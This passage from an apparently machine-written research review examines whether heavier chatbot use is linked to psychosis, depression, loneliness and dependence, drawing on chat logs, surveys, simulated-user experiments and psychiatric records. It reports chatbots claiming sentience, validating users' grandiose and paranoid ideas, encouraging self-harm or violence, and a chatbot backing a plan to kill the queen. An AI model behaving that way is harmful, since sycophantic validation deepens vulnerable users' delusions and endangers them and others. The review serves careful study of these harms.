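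This is stronger evidence for an effect of length than the test with Lee, because the final stretch of conversation stayed the same and the analysis partly accounted for what came before. The analysis did not adjust for the users' own earlier messages, though, which may also have been delusional. The judge was a language model that was also given the earlier messages, so a longer history could have changed its scores as well as GPT-5.4's replies.

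The result also seems to conflict with Nicholls and colleagues' finding that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Instant, became safer as the conversation got longer. Lee's conversation builds to an obvious delusion about a simulated world. The real conversations were more varied and personal, so a longer history may not have made the user's illness as clear. The comparisons also started from different points, because GPT-5.4 usually had some of the conversation before the researchers added more. Either difference could explain the conflict, and researchers could test this by running both tests on one model.

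### Simulated users

These tests fix the user's messages in advance, so they cannot show how a reply affects what the user writes next. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user instead. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums on subjects such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. They gave the model five of each person's posts and told it to write in that person's style. For comparison, the model also imitated people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. The simulated users talked with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models for 34 turns.

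A classifier gave each turn a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1, based on how closely the turn resembled posts from the first group of forums. In conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by 0.021 per turn for the first group and fell by 0.013 for the comparison group. The smaller models gave similar results, and the pattern was the same in runs of 20 and 50 turns. The rise probably slowed during the conversations, because a straight line with the first group's slope and average score of 0.75 would reach about 1.10 by turn 34, above the maximum of 1.

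In another set of conversations, the researchers told the chatbot the user's current score before each reply. With GPT-5, the score then fell by 0.019 per turn, even though the simulated users were based on the same group of people. Whether the score rose or fell as a conversation got longer therefore depended on how the chatbot replied, not on length alone.

However, a language model imitating a paranoid person cannot become ill, lose sleep, or grow more convinced of a belief. It may also follow a calmer partner more readily than someone with a fixed delusion would. The classifier learned from forum posts, so its score may partly reflect the topic of conversation rather than how delusional the language is. The experiment shows that replies can make a written conversation more or less delusional, but researchers would have to study people to find out whether replies also change beliefs.

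### What 19 people's logs contain

The conversations in DelusionEval came from logs that some of the same researchers had analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Nineteen people who reported psychological harm, or their families, had supplied the logs, which contained 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages came from chats with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82 and the longest had 5,067.

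The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then used a version of Gemini 3 to score each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, with the three previous messages as context. They counted scores of at least 7 as a match, or at least 9 for some codes.

They then checked 560 of these judgments by hand. Agreement between the model and the majority of human raters was 0.57 (Cohen's kappa). The model tended to find too many matches. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, it found 49 matches in 280 messages, while the human majority found 25. Rates based on the model's coding may therefore be about twice as high as human raters would have found, though the error varies by code.

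The model classified 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. Two researchers checked every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, 17% and 33%.

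None of these figures is an estimate of risk, because everyone in the study reported harm and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Other people may have had equally long and strange conversations and stayed well, but they had no reason to send in their logs. Without those logs, nobody can calculate whether heavy users are more likely to become ill, or by how much.

### Content as a cause of length

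The researchers also tested which messages predicted that a conversation would go on for longer. For each code, they fitted this equation to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × fraction completed

The code variable is 1 if the message matches the code and 0 otherwise. The fraction completed is how far through the conversation the message comes, so it is 0.5 at the halfway point. The ratio e^β₁ is the number of messages remaining after a message with the code, divided by the number remaining after one without it at the same relative position. Romantic messages, whether from the user or the chatbot, predicted longer conversations, with a ratio of more than 2. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient also predicted longer conversations.

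This does not establish that romantic messages keep people talking, because the fraction completed depends on the conversation's final length. At the halfway point, a 100-message conversation has 50 messages left and a 400-message conversation has 200. If romantic messages are more common in long conversations, they will predict more remaining messages even if they have no effect on what follows. A better test would compare messages the same distance from the start, such as the fiftieth message of every conversation.

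The equation also does not account for differences between the 19 people. A lonely person, for example, may write more romantic messages and have longer conversations. The researchers acknowledge that romance and claims of sentience could either promote excessive use or result from it.

The content of a conversation may still affect its length. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and people may well stay longer with a chatbot that seems to return their affection. If validating replies both harm users and keep them talking, longer conversations will be associated with more harm even if the extra time itself does no harm.

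If the extra hours also do harm, for instance by reducing the user's sleep, adjusting for length would hide part of the replies' effect. Someone already becoming manic may instead stay up all night typing grandiose ideas, and the chatbot may agree with them. A record of total hours would look the same in all these cases.

A study that combines users of different chatbots could also miss a real link between conversation length and harm. If long delusional conversations make GPT-4o more dangerous and Claude Opus 4.5 safer, as in the test with Lee, the two effects could cancel out in the combined data.

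## Do heavier chatbot users have more psychological problems?

Finding out whether heavier chatbot users are worse off requires studying people, because tests on language models only show what chatbots write. Researchers have compared heavier and lighter users in several surveys, but they questioned most participants only once, which can establish an association but not its cause. The results vary with the outcome studied and how use was measured. Few of the surveys could show whether risk rises steadily with use or is higher only among the heaviest users.

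### Psychosis risk in young adults

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) came closest to addressing psychosis. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and analysed the answers of 952. Respondents completed a 21-item questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis and rated how much each one distressed them. Buck and Maheux counted a distress score of 20 or more as elevated risk.

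By that definition, 28% of the sample was at elevated risk. A high score means a clinician interviewing the person would be more likely to find a real risk, but psychotic illness is so rare that most of this group will never develop it. The survey therefore concerns milder symptoms, not psychosis itself.

Distress scores were similar whether or not people had ever used generative AI, averaging 13.9 among the 89% who had and 13.1 among the rest. But 47% of people who used it several times a day were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users (odds ratio 2.56, interval 1.71 to 3.83). The odds ratio was 2.10 for having six or more conversations a day (interval 1.36 to 3.25) and 1.70 for having used AI on the day of the survey (interval 1.25 to 2.32).

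For sessions longer than 30 minutes, the odds ratio for psychosis risk was 1.32, with an interval from 0.84 to 2.08, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a doubling of the odds. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists use for "more than 30 minutes per day" among the significant findings. The results table does not support that claim, and the survey question was about minutes per session, not per day.

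The survey does not show that long sessions are safe, either. Only 95 people said their sessions typically lasted more than 30 minutes, and that category includes both 35-minute and five-hour sessions. Someone who usually asked quick questions but occasionally stayed up all night with a chatbot would have been counted in the short-session group.

Buck and Maheux divided every measure of use into two categories, so they could not test whether problems increased gradually with use. The mean distress score was 13.1 among people who had never used AI, 12.7 among those who used it less than several times a day, and 21.8 among those who used it several times a day. Only the most frequent users had a noticeably higher average, but the middle group includes both people who had tried AI once and people who used it every day, so its average would hide any rise within the group.

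Buck and Maheux also did not adjust the odds ratios, so differences in sleep, drug use, loneliness or age could account for part of the association.

Psychosis risk was also related to what people used AI for. Of those at elevated risk, 47% regarded AI as a therapist, compared with 22% of the others. Distress scores correlated at 0.33 with using AI for emotional support but only 0.15 with using it to automate tasks. Participants also rated 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Among those at elevated risk, 24% agreed that AI helped them understand secret messages intended only for them, compared with 7% of the others. Some of the statements are poor evidence of delusions. For example, a well-informed person might believe that AI systems use people's data to influence world events. Buck and Maheux compared these experiences with psychosis risk but did not report whether heavier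 users had more of them, which would have been a more direct test of whether harm rises with use.

### What 185 reports of harm can show

The 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* describe much more serious problems. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected them through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the people affected and the rest from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians who read the reports found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of them, and four reports described a death by suicide.

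The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, and the researchers suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use. But the median comes from only 64 reports, half of which gave a length between 5 and 24 months, and it measures the time since people started using the chatbot, not how much they used it. A year of use may also be ordinary, because when Liu and colleagues surveyed regular users of companion chatbots who were not selected for harm, 44% had used them for a few months and 35% for about a year.

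The raters noted intensive use in 42 of the 185 reports, or 22.7%. This is probably an underestimate, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask how much the person had used the chatbot. But as with the 19 people's chat logs, even an accurate percentage would mean little without a comparison group. If 10% of similar people without harm had used chatbots intensively, the odds ratio would be

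(0.227 ÷ 0.773) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 2.6

If 22.7% of unharmed users also used chatbots intensively, the odds ratio would be 1. If 40% did, it would be 0.44, and intensive users would appear safer than others.

Finding a comparison group afterwards would not fully solve the problem. Someone who talked to ChatGPT every night before becoming psychotic has more reason to blame it and contact a support group than someone who became equally ill after asking it for a few recipes. The reports would therefore contain too many heavy users even if use had no effect. Nobody can calculate the absolute risk either, because nobody knows how many other users had similar experiences and did not report them. The researchers describe the reports as an early safety signal, not as evidence of prevalence or causation.

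### Depression

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, which 20,847 people answered in April and May 2025. Participants completed a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 and chose one of seven frequencies of AI use, from never to multiple times a day. Seven categories are enough to test whether symptoms rise step by step with use.

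After adjustment for age, income, education and other characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (interval 0.55 to 1.62), and people who used it multiple times a day scored 0.86 points higher (interval 0.35 to 1.37). Both differences are small, and they are statistically indistinguishable from each other, so there is no sign that symptoms kept rising from daily to more frequent use. People who used AI at least daily had 1.29 times the odds of moderate or severe depression.

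Work use could explain why the association with depression levels off among the most frequent users. Nearly half of the people who used AI at least daily used it for work, and depression was associated with personal use but not with work or school use. If many of the most frequent users were writing code or emails, frequency would be a poor guide to how much they talked to a chatbot about their lives. The association was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among those aged 18 to 24, the age group in which first episodes of psychosis are most common. Perlis and colleagues also checked whether AI use merely reflected a lot of time online, but adjusting for social media use did not change the association.

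In *Beyond Frequency*, Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026) surveyed 3,283 students in China, mostly in Guangxi, and found no association between how often they used AI and either depressive symptoms or life satisfaction. The frequency question covered only use for study or work, so it may have missed long personal conversations. More frequent users felt more competent with AI, which was associated with fewer depressive symptoms, but they were also more anxious when they could not use it, which was associated with more symptoms. These opposing associations could partly cancel out in a simple comparison of frequent and infrequent users.

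Some surveys measure a type of use that psychological problems make more likely. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults, found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. People without such symptoms have less reason to seek that support, so one would expect this result whether the support helped or harmed those who used it.

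### Loneliness

Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) found that older adults who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not (*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*). They surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 used AI for company, reassurance or sharing their feelings. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, these users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users with a similar number of human contacts. The difference was 1.6 points among people with fewer friends and relatives to turn to, and 0.7 among those with more.

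Loneliness did not clearly differ with the amount of use. Chen and colleagues grouped users by whether they talked to AI less than weekly, on one to four days a week, or on at least five days a week. Each step up was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness (interval −0.27 to 0.34). If the relationship is linear, this rules out an increase of more than about 0.7 points from the lowest group to the highest. Emotional dependence, which the researchers measured with items such as difficulty ending conversations, was much more strongly associated with loneliness. Each additional point on its five-point scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness.

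Two people who talked to a chatbot equally often could therefore differ greatly in loneliness. The survey cannot show that companionship reduced anyone's loneliness. The researchers recruited volunteers through community health centres, and people who found AI comforting may have been more likely to keep using it. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a similar result from a large study of Japanese adults, in which users of AI companions reported better well-being, especially if they were very lonely.

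Among younger people, by contrast, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not, according to a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). This comparison is also by type of use, so it cannot show whether loneliness rises with hours of use.

Liu and colleagues measured session length and found a slight correlation with loneliness, but it was no longer significant after they adjusted for personality, social network and problematic use. Long sessions may make people lonely partly by leading to problematic use, though, so adjusting for it could hide part of a real effect. One group, 18% of the sample, had long sessions and scored high on problematic use but was less lonely than average.

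*Living with AI Companions* reports a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. The intensity of their use at the start had no direct association with later well-being, after adjustment for earlier well-being and use at the second survey. People who were using chatbots intensely at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The survey measured intensity with the scale that includes pride in using chatbots, so it provides only indirect evidence about the amount of use.

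### Dependence

Heavier use is more strongly associated with dependence, but this association is harder to interpret. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Frequency of use had a correlation of 0.53 with how dependent people felt. Those who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while those who didn't feel dependent typically used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups.

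Part of this correlation is true by definition, because participants often described dependence as frequent use itself, such as turning to a chatbot before trying anything else. They mostly talked about homework, decisions and coding. Of the 74 people who felt dependent, only five reported using chatbots for companionship, and the group as a whole disagreed on average with the statements in existing questionnaires on AI dependence. Their dependence differs from the distress that Chen and colleagues asked about.

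Liu and colleagues measured problematic chatbot use with a questionnaire adapted from one about the internet. Scores correlated at 0.30 with session length and 0.34 with frequency, far above the correlations with loneliness in the same people. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also reports that problematic use is associated with worse mental health. But problematic use includes symptoms such as withdrawal from other people, so its link with poor mental health does not establish that hours of use matter. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies that did not establish that bonds with robots and chatbots are a distinct behavioural addiction.

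All these surveys relied on people's own estimates of their use, but Phang and colleagues had OpenAI's logs. In late 2024 they built up a group of "power users" of ChatGPT's voice mode by adding anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on a given day. One day of heavy use was enough to qualify, so the group may include people who usually used voice mode moderately. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

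In November 2024, 1,743 power users and 2,333 people in the comparison group answered a short survey. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, and to feel upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey was an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website, so it missed people who used only the app, even though voice mode was at first available only on phones.

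Automated classifiers found signs of emotional involvement, such as affection or requests for support, more often in power users' conversations. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English and found that most of these signs were rare or absent in the majority of users. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

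Phang and colleagues chose this top tenth by how often each sign appeared, not by how much people talked to ChatGPT. The result shows that emotional involvement is concentrated in a small group, but not that it increases with use. Most power users showed little of it. In the trial that ran alongside this study, the researchers ranked people by minutes of use, and the heaviest users reported more dependence.

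### How the pattern compares with cannabis

The table lists the main associations. A correlation shows that an outcome tends to rise with use, but not whether it rises steadily or jumps among the heaviest users.

| Outcome | Study | Measure of dose | Association | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis risk | Buck and Maheux | Ever used | None | Not tested |
| Psychosis risk | Buck and Maheux | Several times a day | Odds ratio 2.56 | Not tested |
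| Psychosis risk | Buck and Maheux | Six or more conversations a day | Odds ratio 2.10 | Not tested |
| Psychosis risk | Buck and Maheux | Sessions over 30 minutes | Odds ratio 1.32, not significant | Not tested |
| Depression | Perlis and colleagues | Frequency, seven levels | About 1 point higher with daily use | No further rise above daily use |
| Depression | Cao and colleagues | Frequency, five levels | None | None |
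| Loneliness | Chen and colleagues | Any companionship use | 1.2 points lower | Not applicable |
| Loneliness | Chen and colleagues | Frequency, three levels | None among users | None |
| Loneliness | Liu and colleagues | Session length | Correlation 0.10, none after adjustment | Very weak |
| Problematic use | Liu and colleagues | Session length; frequency | Correlations 0.30; 0.34 | Upward trend |
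| Feeling dependent | Milton and colleagues | Frequency | Correlation 0.53 | Upward trend |
| Emotional reliance | Phang and colleagues | Voice messages in one day | Slightly higher in power users | Not tested |

As with cannabis, frequent chatbot use is a better indicator of psychosis risk than whether someone has ever used a chatbot. Average scores in Buck and Maheux's survey were flat until the heaviest category of use. This pattern looks a little like the curve that Robinson and colleagues fitted for cannabis, on which the risk was small below weekly use.

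But the cannabis curve came from ten studies that measured psychosis at several levels of use, while Buck and Maheux compared only two levels and measured symptoms with a questionnaire. Adjustment would probably lower their odds ratio of 2.56. Di Forti and colleagues' figure for daily cannabis use fell from 6.2 to 3.2 after adjustment. If Buck and Maheux's odds ratio shrank by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, it would be about 1.8. Nobody knows whether it would shrink by more or less.

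The cannabis findings were also consistent across many studies, whereas only one of these chatbot surveys measured psychosis risk. Buck and Maheux had no measure of potency, which Di Forti and colleagues could estimate from the type of cannabis.

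## Do people who are already becoming ill turn to chatbots more?

In Buck and Maheux's survey, people who used AI several times a day were more likely to have experiences that can precede psychosis. Those experiences may have come first and led to the frequent use, much as self-medication might explain part of the link between cannabis and psychosis. If so, heavy users would include many future patients even if chatbots caused no harm.

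### Why early illness could lead to more use

Early psychosis is confusing because strangers' remarks or car number plates may begin to seem meaningful, and the person wants an explanation. Julia Sheffield, who studies psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, thinks being "hungry for answers" makes people at this stage vulnerable to chatbots, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A chatbot replies at any hour and for as long as the user keeps writing, whereas a friend may become alarmed or bored.

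Many young people already ask chatbots about their mental health. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for this purpose, compared with 13% of everyone aged 12 to 21. Some of them will be asking about the first signs of psychosis.

People who are becoming ill also tend to withdraw from others. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that isolation leads people to talk to chatbots more often or for longer. It adds that socially anxious people may prefer chatbots to human company because there is no risk of rejection.

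People who sleep poorly are awake when their friends are in bed, which leaves more hours for a chatbot. People in mania have more energy and sleep less, so typing to a chatbot all night may result from the mania, like the many showers Sarma's patient took. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause of the psychosis.

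The same behaviour can be a harm of chatbot use or an early symptom of illness. Morrin lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people among the less obvious harms of chatbots, but notes that all three may come before a person's mental health gets markedly worse.

### Early illness or a shared cause

This kind of reverse causation is easy to confuse with confounding. Psychosis often begins after a trigger in someone with an underlying vulnerability. Michigan Medicine's examples of triggers are the first use of a strong drug, a break-up and a bereavement. Any of these could also lead someone to talk to a chatbot, as the death of Ms. A's brother eventually did.

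Suppose a student's relationship ends in May, he talks to a chatbot every night in June, and he enters hospital with psychosis in August. If the break-up both brought on the psychosis and left his evenings empty, the break-up is a confounder. But the illness may have begun in March, when he became suspicious of people. If that suspicion helped to end the relationship and later led him to talk to the chatbot every night, the conversations were a result of the illness. In either case, he would have become ill without the chatbot.

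Researchers can adjust for break-ups if they know who had one, but to rule out an earlier illness they need a record of the student's symptoms from before June. That record may not exist, because few people see a psychiatrist when they first become suspicious of others.

### A gradient with no effect behind it

Suppose that 100,000 people use chatbots and 1,000 of them are in a prodrome. Over the next year, 10% of the prodromal users and 0.05% of the others develop psychosis. Suppose also that chatbots have no effect on anyone's risk, but half of the prodromal users are heavy users, compared with a tenth of the others.

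| | Light use | Medium use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prodromal users | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Other users | 59,400 | 29,700 | 9,900 |
| Expected cases, prodromal users | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Expected cases, other users | 29.7 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Overall risk | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.53% |

The risk rises with each level of use, and heavy users have 6.3 times the risk of light users. A researcher who did not know which users were already becoming ill would see a steep dose–response relationship. If the researcher analysed those users and the others separately, the relationship would disappear.

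The example has more cases than a real population would, but the ratio depends mainly on the share of cases that begin with a prodrome. In the example, 100 of about 150 cases do, or about two thirds, which is at the upper end of the estimates for real first episodes.

A much smaller difference in use would still produce a gradient in risk. If 50% of the prodromal users were light users, 30% medium and 20% heavy, most of them would not be unusually heavy users, but heavy users would still have 1.9 times the risk of light users. Many cannabis studies found an association of about that size after adjustment.

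Screening people for early symptoms only partly solves the problem. If a questionnaire identified 60% of the prodromal users in the original example and the researchers excluded them, the ratio would fall only from 6.3 to 3.9. If it identified 90%, the ratio would still be 1.9.

Cannabis researchers could also exclude cases that appeared within several years of the reported use. This is much harder with chatbots, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. With a three-year gap, a study of people who became ill in 2026 could count only their chatbot use from 2023 or earlier, before GPT-4o came out. The gap would reduce the problem of reverse causation but leave out the model used in many of the published cases.

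### What psychiatric records show

Clinicians at Vanderbilt noticed more patients with delusions about AI and searched the medical centre's records. The resulting study, by Bergson and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. It covers 215,712 people who received mental health care at the centre between December 2022 and April 2026.

The researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. According to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters then read the notes and divided the 73 remaining patients into three groups:

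- 28 had AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had made their symptoms worse;
- 17 had used chatbots in a neutral way, for example to find recipes;
- 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes did not mention any chatbot use.

The 28 patients with AI psychosis were 0.013% of the 215,712 people in the records. This percentage does not measure the risk of chatbot use, because the researchers did not know how many of those people used chatbots and could find only the use that somebody had written down.

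Лищук (2026) reports in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* that chatbot use was part of the first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%). The share was 18% among neutral users and 29% among patients who only had delusions about AI. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger, and more of them had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, which doctors often use when it is too early to be more specific. Their histories of psychiatric admissions, medication and suicide attempts did not differ significantly from the other groups'.

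The result suggests that people are especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychosis, but differences in how clinicians question patients could alone put more first episodes in the AI psychosis group. Clinicians often question new patients closely about the weeks before they became ill, in search of a trigger, and may have less reason to ask someone with a twenty-year history of schizophrenia about ChatGPT. Younger people may also use chatbots more and are more likely to be in a first episode, and the groups are too small to separate the effects of age and early illness.

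The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each case of AI psychosis, using four categories that Flathers, Roux and Torous had proposed in *The Lancet*. The last column of the table shows what each role implies would have happened to the same person without a chatbot.

| Role | Meaning | Cases | Implied course without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 | No illness, or a later one |
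| Amplifier | Made existing symptoms worse by reinforcing distorted ideas | 18 | A milder illness |
| Co-author | Developed a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 1 | Similar illness, perhaps less dangerous behaviour |
| Object | Became the subject of the delusion | 6 | Similar illness, different delusion |

Torous gave the Harvard Gazette examples of a chatbot as the co-author of a delusion and as its object. As a co-author, a chatbot supported a British teenager's claim to be an assassin before he broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the queen. A chatbot would be the object if someone who was developing schizophrenia came to believe that it had supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away from that person would probably not prevent the schizophrenia.

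The raters considered the chatbot a catalyst in only three cases, although 17 of the 28 patients were in a first episode. They therefore judged that it played some other role in at least 14 first episodes. They put 18 patients in the amplifier group, so at least seven of those must have been in a first episode (17 + 18 − 28 = 7). This fits the idea that many people were already becoming ill when the chatbot made them worse.

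Torous uses "amplifier" only for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, while the Vanderbilt raters required only existing symptoms. Some of the seven patients might not be amplifier cases by Torous's definition.

The raters also had to judge cause from notes that other people had written for other purposes. An amplifier case would look like a catalyst case if nobody had noticed the patient's early suspicions, and the reverse could happen if a relative later remembered a few odd remarks. Nobody has clinically validated the rating system. Even if every rating was correct, with only 28 cases the true share of catalysts could be anywhere between about 2% and 28%.

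Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers point to the model's well-documented sycophancy. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so one would expect about 16 cases in that time if they had been equally common throughout. But chatbot use also grew over those years, and clinicians who had read about AI psychosis may have begun to ask about it.

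A Danish study, described in Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), found similar cases. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched more than ten million clinical notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025, on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested, and found 181 notes on 126 patients.

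Two of the researchers read the notes independently and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have been harmful. Eleven had worsening delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had looked for ways to injure themselves, and five had used chatbots to count calories in a way that aggravated an eating disorder. A few had worsening mania. Others had obsessive-compulsive disorder and had used chatbots compulsively to relieve intrusive thoughts.

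The Danish notes also contain some direct evidence that illness leads to chatbot use. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots to learn about their symptoms, as informal therapy, or for company when they felt lonely. These patients had a reason to use a chatbot that healthy people lack. The researchers counted this use as constructive.

Staff in the region do not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the study probably missed many cases. Østergaard thinks it found only "the tip of the iceberg". But staff may also have been more likely to record chatbot use when it seemed to have done harm, so we cannot use the figure of 38 out of 126 patients to estimate what share of patients who use chatbots come to harm. The researchers acknowledge that the patients might have deteriorated anyway.

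Neither study compared heavier and lighter users. Sheffield now urges psychiatrists to ask patients how much they use AI and what for. Notes that recorded the answers and the date of the first symptoms would be far more useful for studying how the amount of use affects risk.

### Following people over time

Researchers can avoid relying on what clinicians happened to record by questioning the same people repeatedly. Most such studies of AI concern distress, dependence or loneliness. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the evidence on adolescents as especially limited.

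*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. The share with AI dependence, which the researchers define as excessive use with an addictive tendency, rose from 17% to 24%. Adolescents who were more anxious or depressed in spring were more dependent on AI in autumn, after the researchers adjusted for dependence in spring. Dependence in spring did not predict more anxiety or depression in autumn.

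The adolescents' motives helped to explain the link between distress and dependence. Distress predicted using AI to escape from problems or for company, and these motives predicted dependence. Use for entertainment or practical tasks did not explain the link. However, with only two surveys, the researchers could not measure distress, motive and dependence in sequence. They estimated how strongly spring distress predicted autumn motives and how strongly spring motives predicted autumn dependence, then combined the two estimates.

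The study mostly concerns older technology, since its definition of AI included voice assistants and social robots, and most or all of the answers predate ChatGPT. About a quarter of the 5,057 participants dropped out, and they differed slightly from those who stayed in anxiety, depression and dependence. The sample was far too small to reveal an effect on psychosis.

Huang and colleagues used a cross-lagged model, like the one Griffith-Lendering and colleagues applied to cannabis. Here too, the result can be read as causal only if no unmeasured factor, such as conflict at home, contributed to both distress in spring and dependence in autumn.

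The basic model also mixes lasting differences between people with changes in the same person. Some adolescents may always be both more anxious and more attached to technology than their classmates, which can make one score predict the other. More complex models separate each person's usual level from temporary changes, but they normally require at least three surveys.

Inexact answers can cause a similar error. Suppose each adolescent's true dependence never changes, distress has a correlation of 0.3 with it, and half of the variation in the dependence scores is random noise. Because the spring score measures true dependence imperfectly, distress still helps predict the later score. The model would estimate that distress has an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations on later dependence, although the true effect is zero.

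If a week of heavy use makes someone anxious for a fortnight, a survey six months later will usually miss it. The model also estimates an average effect, so severe harm to one adolescent in a thousand would barely change the result. So the finding that dependence did not predict later distress is weak evidence that AI is safe for everyone.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found signs that emotional isolation and chatbot use influence each other. People who felt emotionally isolated later turned to chatbots for company more often, and increased use predicted more emotional isolation four months later (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*).

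The second link appeared only on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Social connection tends to be more stable than emotional isolation, so there may have been too little change to detect within a year. The link with isolation could also be a chance finding. The analyses were exploratory and used self-reported data, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

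In both studies, people who felt worse went on to use or depend on AI more. The studies differ on whether AI then made people feel worse, unsurprisingly, since one asked 13-year-olds about dependence on any kind of AI and the other asked adults about companionship. A third study, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, surveyed students three times. Those who depended more on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which was indirectly associated with less anxiety. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple path from dependence to anxiety, but not as proof that dependence protects anyone.

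Research on older technology is similarly mixed. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* cites studies that ran repeated surveys and found that smartphone addiction and depressive symptoms each predicted the other.

### When illness and use increase each other

Dohnány and colleagues propose that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's mistakes. Their paper's title refers to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In their account, a user expresses a suspicion and the chatbot's reply supports it. The user becomes more convinced and writes something stronger, which influences the next reply. The user may also grow attached to the chatbot and see less of other people, who might have questioned the belief.

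Training can contribute to this, because developers adjust models partly according to how people rate replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Dohnány and colleagues include two psychiatrists who have seen similar patterns in British patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

They also ran about 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Each conversation lasted 10 turns and concerned a worrying event at work. The researchers varied the simulated users' level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia in either the simulated user or the chatbot increased paranoia in the other. Like Shimgekar and colleagues' experiment, this one used simulated users, so it cannot show what happens to people's beliefs or whether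 people spend more time with chatbots as they become ill.

Illness may increase the harm from each hour of chatbot use as well as the number of hours. People with psychosis tend to draw firm conclusions from little evidence and to see intentions where there are none. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that these tendencies make it easier for a user and a chatbot to build a delusion together. Researchers who exclude people with early symptoms to rule out reverse causation may therefore exclude the people whom chatbots harm most.

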